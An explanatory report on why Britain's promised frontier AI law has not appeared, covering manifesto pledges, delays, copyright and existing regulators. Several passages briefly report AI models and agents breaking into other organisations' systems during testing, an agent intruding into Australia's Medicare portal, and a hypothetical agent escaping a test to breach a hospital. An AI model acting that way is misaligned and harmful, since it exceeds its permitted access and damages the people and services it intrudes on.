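# Britain's missing frontier AI law and its bid to lead on international AI rules

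## What did Britain promise on frontier AI?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Policy writers call the few companies that train them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, frontier developers. In 2024 the Labour Party promised British voters that it would put legal duties on these companies, and it won the election that July. By late 2026 its government had still not introduced a bill to do so. Meanwhile, it was preparing to ask the leaders of the G20, the group of large economies that Britain chairs in 2027, to adopt an agreement on AI safety.

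Britain wants to lead on international AI rules without having a frontier AI law of its own, and how awkward that is depends on what the government promised. It was fairly firm that the rules would be law and would cover only a few companies, but it said much less about what those companies would have to do.

### Duties, promises and bills

*The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) defines the AI frontier as models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". The most advanced models of 2023 are now far behind the frontier, so a law for frontier developers needs a way to keep up with it, such as a threshold of computing power or a list that ministers can update.

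A binding rule is a duty in law or treaty whose breach has legal consequences, while a voluntary agreement is a promise that no court or regulator can enforce. If a company voluntarily agrees to let government scientists test its next model before release, then skips the test because a rival has just launched something better, the government can do little beyond complaining in public. If a statute requires the test, a regulator can fine the company or take it to court, depending on the powers in the statute. Governments and companies can make voluntary agreements quickly and revise them as the science changes, but the agreements hold only as long as the company wants them to.

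A British government usually turns a policy into binding law through a bill. It often publishes a consultation or a draft bill first, so that the people affected know what it plans. The monarch opens each session of Parliament with the King's Speech, written by ministers, which sets out the laws they mean to propose. The speech has no legal force. A minister must then introduce a bill in the House of Commons or the House of Lords, where members debate its principle, examine it clause by clause and vote on changes. The other House does the same, and the two must agree on one text. That text becomes an Act when it receives Royal Assent, the monarch's formal approval. A bill not finished by the end of the session normally falls, unless Parliament agrees to carry it over. Even an Act may impose no duties until ministers bring the relevant sections into force.

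### No rush to regulate

Labour inherited a policy that had deliberately avoided a frontier AI law. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025), a history of British AI policy from the Centre for the Governance of AI, describes a strategy that had settled by 2022. Existing regulators would oversee how people used AI, with a light touch, and nobody would regulate the underlying technology. ChatGPT's release late that year raised doubts about whether this was enough.

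Rishi Sunak, the Conservative prime minister, answered those doubts in October 2023. In *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (2023), he listed dangers ranging from easier chemical and biological weapons to an unlikely but extreme loss of human control, and he objected that only the companies building AI were testing it for safety. He said Britain's answer was "not to rush to regulate", because his government had a presumption in favour of innovation and because nobody could write sensible laws for something they did not yet fully understand. He proposed to build up the state's knowledge instead. He had already put £100 million into a taskforce, and he now announced an AI Safety Institute that would examine new models from inside government. The government renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025, according to TechRepublic's *Fears Grow Over Delay of UK AI Safety Bill*. Both names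 are abbreviated to AISI.

Sunak's second reason is a good one against detailed technical standards, which could be obsolete by the time they took effect. It is much weaker against a law that only requires companies to let the government inspect their models, because inspection is how a government would come to understand them. Sunak wanted companies to allow inspection voluntarily. Labour later planned to make it a legal requirement, according to press reports.

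A week after the speech, he hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, the wartime codebreaking centre. The idea that Britain should bring countries together on AI predated his government. According to Ritchie and colleagues, a House of Lords committee had suggested holding a global summit in London by the end of 2019, though its members were concerned with the ethics of everyday AI and thought talk of superintelligence was overblown.

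Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, signed the Bletchley Declaration along with the European Union. They acknowledged that the most capable models could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm, and resolved to cooperate on understanding the risks. They encouraged developers to be open about how they planned to measure and control dangerous capabilities, and accepted that national approaches might differ. The declaration imposed no legal duty on states or companies and set up no body to monitor the signatories. It was still the first international statement on these risks, and getting the American and Chinese governments to sign the same text was an achievement.

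On the second day, a smaller group of ten countries and the EU, without China, discussed testing with ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. *Safety Testing* (2023), the British chair's account of the session, records the participants' shared view that developers and governments should assess new models before and after release. In his closing remarks, *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit* (2023), Sunak called this a landmark agreement and welcomed the companies' willingness to deepen Britain's "privileged access" to their models. AISI's first job was to have its tests ready for the models due the following year.

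In the chair's statement, the governments recognised their growing role in making sure that outsiders evaluate frontier models "developed within their countries". Eight of the ten companies were American. The statement preserved other governments' responsibility to protect their own citizens wherever a model is deployed, but a British government that relied on the place of development would have covered little beyond Google DeepMind, in London. For the other companies, it depended on goodwill or on a future law that applied to companies abroad.

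The Conservatives never ruled out a frontier AI law. The European Audiovisual Observatory, a Council of Europe body that tracks media law, took their 2024 policy paper to suggest targeted binding requirements for the few organisations building highly capable general-purpose systems. *Labour's plans for AI regulation in the King's speech*, by Deniston, Edwards and Bond of the law firm Bird & Bird, gave a more cautious reading, in which the government would consider binding measures if certain circumstances arose but had no short-term plans for them. *UK AI and data legislation announced in King's Speech*, from the law firm Taylor Wessing, reported persistent rumours that officials were already working on a law to make the voluntary safety tests mandatory. So by the 2024 election the two main parties were closer than their slogans implied. Both were open to binding rules for a few companies,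 though only Labour had committed itself to them.

### The manifesto and the King's Speech

Peter Kyle, who would become technology secretary, had outlined Labour's idea in February 2024. According to Deniston and colleagues, he wanted a statutory code requiring companies to tell the government when they planned to build a system above a certain level of capability. Companies would also have to run safety tests under independent oversight and share the results with ministers.

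None of that detail reached the manifesto. In the chapter *Kickstart economic growth*, the Labour Party promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". The same sentence promised a ban on sexually explicit deepfakes, and it came straight after a plan for an office to help regulators approve new technologies faster. The pledge ruled out another round of voluntary agreements, because the rules would be binding, and a general AI law on the European model, because they would apply only to a handful of developers. It included no date and no description of what the companies would have to do.

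The new government's first King's Speech, on 17 July 2024, used softer wording. In *The King's Speech 2024* (2024), ministers said they would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation" to place requirements on those developing the most powerful models. The same speech was firmer on football, promising that "A Bill will be introduced to establish an independent football regulator". The official text gives the bill's name in brackets after that sentence, as it does for most of its legislative promises, but it names no bill after the sentence on AI. The speech contained more than 35 bills, by the Reuters count in Deccan Herald's *Britain's new government aims to regulate most powerful AI models*, and a frontier AI bill was not among them.

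Read strictly, the government's wording in July 2024 committed it to trying to find a suitable law, but not to introducing one in that session. The government also dropped the word "binding", but this probably means little because requirements in legislation are binding anyway. The loss of a named bill matters more, because Parliament can ask about the progress of one. Deniston and colleagues found nothing about the law's content in the government's background notes either, and thought new ministers might not have had time to work it out. The Conservatives complained of a "mystery bill", a phrase quoted in The Stack's *King's Speech*.

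Ministers had not yet dropped the idea, and four months later they were describing it in public with some confidence.

### The short bill

In November 2024 Kyle told a Financial Times conference that the voluntary testing agreements were working but that leading developers needed a legally binding element. Tech Monitor reported that he planned to present a bill within the parliamentary session. He assured technology companies that it would not become a "Christmas tree bill", to which everybody adds an extra clause, and Computing reported that it would focus only on the most advanced models. The Tony Blair Institute, a think tank advising on the bill's design, summarised the press accounts in *Getting the UK's legislative strategy for AI right*. According to those accounts, the bill would make the companies' existing safety commitments legally binding and turn AISI into an arm's-length body,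 a public body that works at some distance from ministers.

Lord Vallance, the science minister, gave the fullest ministerial account in a Lords debate on 21 November 2024, reprinted in Parallel Parliament's *Large Language Models and Generative AI (Communications and Digital Committee Report)* (2024). He said the law would apply to a small number of developers and concentrate on systems "coming tomorrow, not the ones we have today". It would build on the voluntary commitments from the Bletchley and Seoul summits. It would also give AISI a statutory footing, so that its existence and functions would rest on an Act of Parliament rather than a minister's decision. A hospital or power station that used AI would get no new rules from the law and would stay under its existing regulator. Vallance thought this was closer to the American approach than to the European one.

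According to TechMarketView (2025), the original plan was a short bill on large language models, the type of system behind ChatGPT, that would have required companies to submit their models to AISI for testing. Tech Monitor's *UK defers AI regulation bill* contains the same account and draws on the Guardian. Under this plan, testing that companies had allowed voluntarily would have become compulsory. Kyle seems to have intended little beyond that. *UK's AI safety code won't be stricter when made law* (Hersey, 2024) reports that he told MPs in December that developers would not face stricter conditions on safety testing once the voluntary framework became law.

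When peers asked Vallance about mandatory safety testing, he replied that the voluntary model, which had made big companies want to come to AISI, was "the correct one". According to *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report*, a summary by SCL, a society for technology lawyers, the government's formal reply to the Commons committee also said that putting AISI on a statutory footing was meant to strengthen its *voluntary* collaboration with developers. Kyle's plan of February 2024 was different, since the companies would have run the tests themselves and given the government the results.

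Ministers may have meant to make some commitments binding, such as publishing safety plans, while keeping AISI's access to the models voluntary, or they may not have decided. The press accounts of a duty to hand over models agree with one another, but they don't look independent, and nobody has published a clause that would settle the question. The safest description is that the government planned to turn some of the existing voluntary arrangements into law, and that mandatory testing by AISI was the most widely reported candidate.

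Even that candidate was modest, because a duty to submit a model for testing doesn't oblige anyone to make the model safe. None of the published accounts mentions a power to delay a release or order a fix, even if AISI found that a model gave real help to someone building a biological weapon. Ministers never said what threshold would bring a developer under the law, what the penalty for refusing would be, or how the law would reach a company that trains its models in California and sells access in Britain. It is unclear whether AISI would have enforced the duty or only run the tests. Doing both would have given it more leverage over companies, but it might have lost some of the easy cooperation that Vallance valued.

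A consultation would normally have answered such questions. Vallance promised an extensive one, and the government said in its reply to the committee that it would publish its proposals shortly. Around March 2026 Lord Holmes, a peer who had introduced a broader AI bill of his own, described the result in Computer Weekly's *The upcoming King's Speech* as "no bill, no consultation and very little comment". By then ministers had set aside the short bill for a larger one, which did not appear either.

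### Convening, drafting and being bound

Britain's lack of a frontier AI law matters abroad because the government wants to lead on international AI rules. A state can lead in at least three ways, by convening the talks, drafting the rules, or being bound by them.

Britain has shown that it can bring governments together without a frontier AI law. Sunak brought the American and Chinese governments to Bletchley days after telling the public that he would not rush to regulate. The lack of a British scheme may have helped, since no delegation had to worry that the host wanted other countries to copy it. But the declaration they signed was not binding, so the summit is poor evidence of how those governments would negotiate binding duties.

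A country that drafts international rules on frontier AI has to propose which models count as frontier models, what their developers must do and what happens if they refuse. The British government has never published its answers to these questions for its own country. It does have a testing institute with practical experience, which most states lack, and that could make its draft better than one would expect from a country without a frontier AI law. For Britain to be bound by a treaty, ministers would have to ratify it, that is, formally accept its obligations. Parliament would also have to legislate before the treaty could put duties on companies in Britain.

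A state has a credibility gap when it asks others to follow rules that it has not accepted or enacted itself. A large power can sometimes ignore this gap because other governments need its market or its companies. Britain is less able to do so. Ritchie and colleagues point out that it lacks the United States' direct influence over the AI industry, the EU's market power and China's economic weight, so it has to rely more on persuasion. A state may be credible in one part of international rule-making and not in another. For Britain, the doubt is mainly about drafting, because other governments may not accept binding rules from a state that has yet to write any for the frontier developers in its own market.

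## Why has the bill not been introduced?

The government never announced that it had dropped the frontier AI bill. Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, postponed it and then decided to replace it with a larger one, but neither bill was in the King's Speech of May 2026. In public, ministers mostly said they were still refining their proposals. The better-known explanation, that they did not want to upset Donald Trump, comes from anonymous Labour sources. It probably accounts for much of the first delay, in early 2025, but it explains less well why there was still no bill in late 2026. By then the AI minister was arguing that Britain already got what it needed from frontier developers without a law.

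### From "next year" to no date

In November 2024 Kyle gave himself about a year to legislate. Tech Monitor reported that Britain would legislate on AI risks in 2025, and the law firm Linklaters understood that he would introduce a bill in Parliament that year. A consultation was due first, and SCL reported that in January 2025 the government was still saying it would follow shortly.

By 10 February the timetable had become vague. Lord Vallance, the science minister, told the Lords that the government was still refining its proposals and looked forward to "engaging extensively in due course", according to the Hansard extract on Parallel Parliament (2025).

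Later that month the Guardian reported that ministers had delayed the bill until the summer at the earliest. Computing's *Government delays new AI Bill for six months* repeats two anonymous accounts of its progress. A senior Labour source said there were still "no hard proposals in terms of what the legislation looks like". Another source suggested that officials had prepared a bill before Christmas, but that ministers were reluctant to introduce it because it could make Britain less attractive to AI companies. Both accounts could be roughly true if officials had drafted a text that ministers never agreed to.

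In March the department was promising a public consultation "in due course", according to *Fears Grow Over Delay of UK AI Safety Bill to Appease Trump* (Jackson, 2025). On 29 April Vallance told Lord Holmes that the government was "continuing to refine our proposals" (Parallel Parliament, 2025). *UK's AI law to focus on levels of intelligence yet to exist* (Hersey, 2025) reported that he also signalled the law would focus on artificial general intelligence, usually taken to mean AI that matches people at most mental work, and on superintelligence, which would far exceed them. Hersey took this to mean that the bill would be reserved for more advanced systems than people had expected. The change may have been smaller than that, because Vallance had already said in November that the law was for future systems, but a bill about systems that do not exist yet is easier to postpone.

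In June 2025 Kyle changed the plan. He now intended to introduce a "comprehensive" AI bill in the next parliamentary session, according to TechMarketView, and Tech Monitor reported that it would cover copyright as well as safety. The year before, he had assured technology companies that the bill would not become a "Christmas tree", loaded with additional measures. The Guardian's sources correctly expected the next session to open in about May 2026. Parliament had taken 14 months to pass the Crime and Policing Act, finishing in April 2026. At that pace, a frontier bill introduced at the start of the new session would have become law in the summer of 2027.

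Later in June an MP asked when the proposals would appear. Chris Bryant, a minister in Kyle's department, replied, "As soon as we have legislative proposals on AI, we will introduce them," according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Taken literally, this meant that the government still had no proposals, five months after saying it would publish them shortly.

Liz Kendall replaced Kyle in September 2025, and Kanishka Narayan, a former technology investor, became the minister for AI. Transformer's *Britain's new AI minister actually 'gets' AI*, a profile from around that time, still mentioned a forthcoming AI bill. But the King's Speech of 13 May 2026 did not include one. Osborne Clarke's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a law firm's briefing, counted 37 bills in the speech and found no plans for further regulation of AI. Jones (2026), in *King's Speech signals diffuse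 UK digital policy agenda, but no AI bill*, contrasted the omission with the manifesto and the 2024 speech, and noted that Labour had repeatedly committed to some form of AI legislation. The 2026 speech did include a Regulating for Growth Bill, which would let businesses test AI products under temporarily relaxed rules.

Two months later Andy Burnham replaced Keir Starmer as prime minister. Computer Weekly's *Kanishka Narayan takes on AI sovereignty in Burnham cabinet* reported that Narayan kept responsibility for AI and gained the right to attend cabinet, with a joint role in the Cabinet Office and a merged department for business, innovation, science and trade.

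### Promises with conditions

In August 2026 Narayan told Reuters that ministers would consider regulation if the voluntary arrangements with developers no longer protected the public. IBTimes UK's *Britain Signals AI Regulation Could Follow* presented this as one of the clearest signs so far that ministers were prepared to legislate. The statement was weaker than Labour's 2024 manifesto, which promised binding rules without conditions, and IBTimes UK reported no test for deciding when the voluntary arrangements had failed. Anthropic had recently disclosed that versions of its Claude models had broken into three companies' computer systems during cybersecurity testing, but Narayan evidently did not think this was enough to justify regulation.

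If ministers wait for the voluntary arrangements to fail before starting on a bill, Britain could spend a year or more with neither working arrangements nor a law. Parliament can pass emergency laws in days, but with little scrutiny, and it would need a draft to work from.

Narayan sounded firmer on 12 October, in a speech at an Imperial College London incubator. "We will use every power at our disposal. We will legislate wherever necessary," he said. In context, the remark was about cyber defence rather than a frontier bill. Eastern Eye's *Kanishka Narayan calls for stronger UK cyber defences against AI threats* reports that he had been talking about a national plan for cyber defence, and that his previous sentence was about making Britain one of the hardest countries in the world to attack using AI. The government was thinking of strengthening the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which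 was already in the Lords and concerns the protection of services such as hospitals and utilities.

Narayan urged frontier developers to listen to their scientists' warnings and not to release a system if they could not control its risks, but imposed no duty on them to do so. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, told ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* that the announcement contained "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers". Ministers were also considering a duty to report serious AI incidents, but she noted that it might fall only on the operators of essential services, who would be the victims of such incidents, and not on the AI companies.

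### Fear of Washington

Neither a shortage of parliamentary time nor public resistance seems to explain the delay. Nearly 22 months passed between Labour's first King's Speech and its second. In a survey by the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, which Tech Monitor cited, 88% of the British public thought the government should have the power to halt AI products that pose severe risks.

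American pressure is a much more plausible explanation. Trump returned to the White House in January 2025, and reports of a delay began the following month. In between, his vice-president, J.D. Vance, attacked "excessive regulation" of AI at a summit in Paris, and Britain joined the United States in declining to sign the summit's statement. Most of the companies a frontier bill would have covered were American. TechMarketView described a concern that closer scrutiny of them could damage broader relations with the US government, and the press linked the delay to a wish to avoid tariffs, according to a commentary from Queen Mary University of London.

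Accounts of the delay rely on fewer independent sources than the number of articles suggests. City AM's *UK government aligns with US with AI regulation delays* cites three Labour sources for the February delay, and Computing and Jackson both draw on the Guardian's anonymous sources. The Queen Mary commentary describes media reports, so it is not separate evidence. Chi Onwurah, the Labour MP who chairs the Commons technology committee, spoke on the record, but she told the Guardian only that her committee had asked Vallance whether the bill was missing because Vance and Elon Musk had criticised Europe's approach. That winter and spring, ministers themselves spoke of refining the proposals and encouraging investment.

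The claim is still probably true of early 2025. The sources came from the governing party, the timing fits, and a minister who had delayed a bill to please a foreign government would have good reason not to say so. The claim is harder to extend to the whole period, because ministers could have published a consultation without binding any American company, although it would have drawn Washington's attention.

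The government was also willing to legislate against American technology companies when it cared enough about the issue. In 2026 it took powers to deal with AI chatbots that produce illegal content, and Kendall was preparing to stop social media companies from serving children under 16. She told MPs that the platforms "had their chance to make it safe and they failed", according to the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Work of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology* (2026). There was no comparable public campaign for frontier testing, so ministers would have gained less support at home from a quarrel with Washington over it.

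American influence had become more direct by then. In July 2026 Liam Byrne, who chairs the Commons business committee, said that the United States had recently delayed Britain's access to some advanced models. LBC's *AI breach of UK cyber defences 'likely, if not inevitable', minister warns*, from October, describes a White House ban on British access to the latest American models, reversed after Narayan lobbied against it. Needing the White House's permission to test models gives the British government another reason to avoid annoying it. But none of these reports connects the ban with the missing bill. When journalists asked Narayan about alignment with the United States, he said that Britain would "go further to keep the British public safe" where it needed to.

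### The copyright dispute

Copyright better explains what happened after June 2025. The government had proposed to let AI companies train their models on copyrighted work unless the owner opted out. Musicians including Elton John and Paul McCartney campaigned against this, and the House of Lords held up a separate data bill over it. A government source told the Guardian that ministers could use the AI bill as a "vehicle to find a solution on copyright", and that the work would start in earnest once the data bill had passed. The data bill became law on 19 June with very few provisions on AI and copyright, according to Osborne Clarke's *Regulatory Outlook*, and gave ministers nine months to report on the options. The prospect of a later AI bill had probably made it easier for ministers to leave copyright out of the data bill.

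Because the bill also had to resolve the copyright dispute, rules for the most dangerous AI models had to wait for a settlement between record labels, publishers and technology companies. According to Osborne Clarke, ministers had told a Lords committee by May 2026 that the government "no longer has a preferred option", and that they would not reform copyright law until they were confident that the reforms would work for the economy and the public.

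Ministers could have left copyright out of the bill, or taken it out again and gone back to the short version. The February delay also came before anyone had reported a plan to include it. So the dispute explains why the comprehensive bill stalled, but not why Kyle gave up a bill he had described as narrow and uncontroversial for one that was bound to be broad and controversial. Perhaps he no longer wanted to introduce the short bill soon, and copyright gave him a respectable reason to wait. That would fit the anonymous accounts from February, though no source says this.

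### Growth and new ministers

Starmer had made AI central to his economic plans. Crowther, in *AI Minister Kanishka Narayan*, called Starmer "a full-on AI believer". According to Jackson, the AI Opportunities Action Plan he released in January 2025 made little mention of safety. The government designated data centres critical national infrastructure and set up AI Growth Zones, where companies can build them faster. In July 2026 Narayan told MPs that the zones programme had supported more than £28 billion of private investment with almost no public money, according to the Business and Trade Committee's *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce* (2026).

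Concern about investment is hard to separate from fear of Washington, because so much of the investment is American. But even if a new president removed the diplomatic objection to a frontier bill, as might happen, a British government worried about investment would still hesitate.

The short bill would probably have put little investment at risk. It would have covered a handful of very large companies, and mostly required them to do what they had already agreed to do. Few of those companies would have been British, and Narayan told the same committee that the government was not trying to spend large sums on a frontier language model of its own. Jackson cites a Microsoft report which found that a five-year delay in rolling out AI could cost Britain more than £150 billion. But that estimate is for slower adoption across the whole economy, and testing a few models before release would not delay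 adoption by anything like five years. Investors might have taken a short bill as a sign that stricter ones would follow. That worry is reasonable, but it applies to almost any first law on a subject, and Labour knew about it when it put the pledge in the growth chapter of its manifesto.

Ministerial turnover made it easier for the government to let the bill slip. Kyle left two months before his own deadline without publishing any proposals for his successor, Kendall, to defend. The PoliticsHome opinion piece *The stakes are too high* urged Kendall to deliver the bill. In July 2026, when MPs asked about her most significant achievements, she named support for British AI companies, the social media ban and her work for women in science and technology. Within weeks there was a new prime minister and a new department.

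However, Kyle had postponed the bill twice before he moved. Vallance, who had given the fullest ministerial account of it, was still science minister in July 2026, and Narayan had been responsible for AI since September 2025. Enough people in office knew the plan that the government could have revived it if it had wanted to.

### Too slow, or not needed

Ministers have also said that AI changes too fast for Parliament to keep up. In early 2024 the Conservatives warned against "quick-fix" rules that would soon be out of date, according to Privacy Laws & Business' *No AI law for now but recognition that it may be needed*. Two years later Narayan told MPs and peers that "static forms of regulation" might not suit what was coming, as the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence* (2026) records. Kendall complained that the Online Safety Act,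 which makes platforms responsible for harmful content, had taken eight years and was still not fully in force.

There is no reason to doubt that ministers were worried a frontier AI bill would date quickly, but they found a way to deal with the same problem elsewhere. In the Crime and Policing Act, they took a power to amend the Online Safety Act through regulations, so that they could deal with new kinds of AI service without a new bill. Darren Jones, then Starmer's chief secretary, said in LBC's *Darren Jones says Westminster must get better at governing* that they had given Kendall legal powers in advance so that she could act more quickly later. Powers that let ministers change Acts of Parliament themselves are usually called Henry VIII powers, and a Conservative peer called this one "the mother of all Henry VIII powers". That is a fair constitutional objection, and it would also apply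 to a frontier bill built the same way, but such a bill would not date quickly.

Narayan's main argument in 2026 was that Britain did not need a statute to get access to the models. He told the Business and Trade Committee in July that, to his knowledge, no country outside the United States had access to models before release because of a legal requirement. He said Britain was the only country outside the United States with such access to the closed models of Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI, and that it had this access because of AISI's expertise, or "capability, not statute". He did not rule out putting access on a statutory footing at some point, but he wanted to know what the government would gain by switching.

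The same committee pressed him on whether Britain could stop a dangerous model from being released. He agreed that it could not, and added that it could not stop capable Chinese models either, since their developers release them openly and British law does not apply to them. He concluded that Britain had to make its infrastructure and society more resilient because it could not contain the technology. He also told Times Radio in December 2026 that he was "incredibly worried" about the possibility of human extinction, according to LBC's *AI minister says he's worried about risk of human extinction*.

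This is the most substantial reason that a named minister has given for not having a law, and part of it is right. AISI needs skilled staff whether or not Parliament passes a bill, and companies may share more with testers they respect than with a regulator they fear. But a law could set a minimum that applies when a company stops cooperating, and leave the rest of the relationship voluntary. The point about Chinese models is an argument against relying on a British law alone, but a weak one against placing duties on companies that do business in Britain. The short bill, as the press described it, would not have stopped any model from being released in any case.

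Kyle had already said in November 2024 that the voluntary arrangements were working, and he had wanted to make them binding anyway. On this question, Narayan was defending a different policy from the one in Labour's manifesto, although the government continued to say it might legislate.

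## Which laws already bind frontier developers in Britain and abroad?

Frontier developers that do business in Britain must obey British laws on personal data, competition, illegal content and consumer protection, and regulators can fine them heavily for breaking them. But none of these laws requires developers to test a model before release or tell the government about its dangerous capabilities, and no regulator can order them to withhold a model because it is dangerous. The EU and California have binding rules on some of this, so most of the companies Labour meant to regulate are already under a foreign frontier AI law.

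### What British regulators can do now

When MPs or peers ask about AI law, ministers tend to point to existing statutes. In February 2026, Baroness Lloyd listed data protection, competition, equality and online safety rules in a written answer on Parallel Parliament. The list is accurate, and some of the laws on it carry strong powers.

Data protection law comes closest to giving a regulator power over models. A developer needs a lawful basis for training on personal data, and must assess the risks before using it in ways likely to endanger people's rights. The data protection regulator can audit the company, fine it up to 4% of its worldwide turnover and order it to stop using the data. In October 2023 the regulator sent Snap, the company behind Snapchat, a preliminary notice about My AI, a chatbot built on OpenAI's technology. A final notice could have stopped Snap offering the chatbot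 to British users until it had properly assessed the privacy risks. Snap redid its assessment, and the regulator closed the case in 2024.

A British regulator can in effect take an AI product off the market, but only because of what the company does with personal data. If a developer found that its next model could help an amateur make a pathogen, the regulator would have no grounds to act as long as the company had handled personal data lawfully.

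The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) can block mergers and set rules of conduct for the largest technology companies. In October 2025 it designated Google's search business, including its AI-generated summaries, for such rules. These powers help rivals and customers, but the CMA cannot use them to keep a dangerous model off the market. According to SCL's *King's Speech 2026* (2026), the government's planned Competition Reform Bill would limit market reviews, which can now take more than three years, to between 18 and 24 months. Even these shorter reviews would be slow compared with how often developers release models.

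The CMA also enforces consumer law, and since April 2025 it has been able to fine companies up to 10% of their worldwide turnover without going to court first. It might have a case against a developer that advertised safety tests it had never run, but probably not against one that made no claims about testing.

Ofcom, the communications regulator, enforces the Online Safety Act, which covers search engines and services where users share content, and therefore only some chatbots. Peers tried to close this gap in March 2026, voting by 203 to 148 to make it an offence to supply a chatbot that promotes terrorism, or one whose supplier had not assessed that risk (De Wolfe, *Lords vote will make it illegal to supply AI chatbots*). Lord Hanson, a Home Office minister, opposed this, partly because the offences would apply only to companies based in Britain. The government wanted a power to amend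 the Act instead. The peers' amendment was unusual in British AI law because it required a risk assessment before supply, though only for one kind of harmful content.

All these laws deal with particular kinds of harm, such as a misused medical record, a misled customer or an illegal image, whereas a frontier bill would cover what a model can do, even before anyone has used it. AISI examines models before release, but only when developers let it.

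### Is frontier training already illegal?

According to Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, Narayan told Labour's conference in autumn 2026 that Britain had already effectively banned superintelligence. He said the country lacked the energy and data centres to build such a system, and that copyright made it "currently illegal to develop a frontier large language model" of the usual kind. He was therefore not going to "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill".

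John Buyers, a partner at the law firm CMS, told Breese that Narayan was "overstating the position under English law". A developer may train on material that it owns or has licensed. Buyers thought Narayan meant the difficulty and cost of getting rights to the enormous datasets that training needs. Copying without permission is unlikely to be a crime. The usual consequence is a civil suit by the owners of the work, who can win damages and perhaps an injunction, or settle for a licence fee and let the training continue.

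British copyright law also restricts only copying done in Britain. Getty Images sued Stability AI in London for using its photographs to train an image generator, but dropped that claim because it had no evidence that the training happened in Britain. In November 2025 the High Court rejected Getty's argument that the finished model was an infringing copy, although Getty obtained permission to appeal. Under that ruling, a company can train its model in California and sell access to it in Britain without breaching British copyright in the training data. Most frontier developers work roughly this way.

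Even a real ban on unlicensed training would be a poor substitute for a safety law, because it would not stop a dangerous model trained entirely on licensed books and would obstruct a harmless one trained on copied songs. The ban might not last either, since ministers had not settled their copyright policy. Narayan's point about energy and data centres describes a shortage that the government is trying to end through its AI Growth Zones. He was right that nobody was about to build superintelligence in Britain, but the promised bill was mainly about models that foreign companies build and British people use.

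### The cyber bill

The most relevant legislation in Parliament in December 2026 was the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. It would extend 2018 regulations that require operators of energy, transport, health, water and digital infrastructure to secure their computer systems and report serious disruption. The regulations also cover online marketplaces, search engines and cloud services. According to the UK government's *Summary of the Bill*, the bill would add data centres, medium and large companies that run other organisations' IT, and companies that control the electricity use of large numbers of smart appliances.

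Regulators could also designate critical suppliers, meaning companies whose failure would badly disrupt an essential service. The government's example is an NHS pathology supplier. A cyberattack on that company in June 2024 led to more than 11,000 postponed appointments and procedures and contributed to a patient's death.

Organisations now have to report an incident only if it has significantly disrupted a service. Under the bill they would also have to report breaches that could have a significant impact, such as hackers getting into a hospital's network, even if they have not yet locked staff out. An organisation would have to send its regulator a first notice within 24 hours of becoming aware of the incident and a fuller report within 72 hours, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026). The National Cyber Security Centre, the government's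 technical authority on cyberattacks, would receive both. Data centres and IT providers would also have to warn customers likely to have been harmed.

Some frontier developers would have duties under the bill because of other services they run, such as Google's cloud computing business. According to Mondaq's *The Cyber Security And Resilience Bill*, the data centre rules would apply to foreign operators that serve Britain, and the threshold would be 1 megawatt of computing equipment, or 10 megawatts for a company that runs the centre only for itself. A developer with a large training cluster in Britain would have to protect the building and its systems, but would not have to find out whether its model could attack a power station.

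If an AI agent escaped from a test in California and broke into a British hospital, the hospital would have to report the breach within 24 hours of noticing it. The developer, which might have logs of everything the agent did, would have no general duty under the 24-hour rule to tell anyone in Britain. Victims can be slow to notice a breach. Neal Swaelens, the chief executive of Manifold Security, told Infosecurity Magazine that an OpenAI agent's intrusion into Australia's Medicare portal took months to be detected and disclosed. A deadline that starts when the victim notices the breach would not have sped up detection.

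Ministers introduced the bill in November 2025, and the Commons passed it on 16 June 2026, according to the UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*. The Lords then amended it. MPs considered those amendments on 24 November, and the Lords were due to consider the Commons' response on 7 December. At the start of December, the bill was close to becoming law, but the two Houses had not yet agreed on the text.

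In 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, released on 1 December, the government promised another amendment to the legislation. This would commit the government to reviewing whether the rules should cover government services. Burnham had just ordered an investigation into an attack on the Department for Work and Pensions. He suspected AI tools had made the attack possible.

The data centre duties, the designation of critical suppliers and incident reporting, including the 24-hour rule, would all need further regulations after Royal Assent before they took effect. The government plans to consult before making those regulations, and businesses would then get time to adjust.

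### The clause on AI agents

In February 2026 the government opposed singling out AI in the bill. The minister told the Commons committee that an AI-specific reporting rule would place "an undue priority on one category or source of risk", and that the bill was "technology-agnostic", according to TheyWorkForYou's *Clause 15*. That was reasonable for a cyber law, since a hospital without its patient records needs help whatever caused the failure.

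Over the summer, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' systems during testing. On 12 October Narayan promised amendments on AI incidents and near misses, including cases where people lose control of a system. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* dates the amendment to 19 October and says regulations and a consultation with industry would follow.

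Commentators differ widely on how far the new clause reaches. Jack Miller, who runs technology at an AI security company, found it too narrow. He wrote in *Cyber security* that it lets the government gather information when an incident results from a "loss of oversight or control" of an AI agent, while near misses would be reported voluntarily, if at all. In the Commons debate in November, Chi Onwurah pressed the minister to name a case the clause would cover, and the minister suggested he might need to reply by letter.

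Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, thought the bill was far too broad. On her reading, it would give the government wide discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, make them test their models and sanction them if they refused. She argued that a developer could come under the bill as a critical supplier if an energy company used the developer's model.

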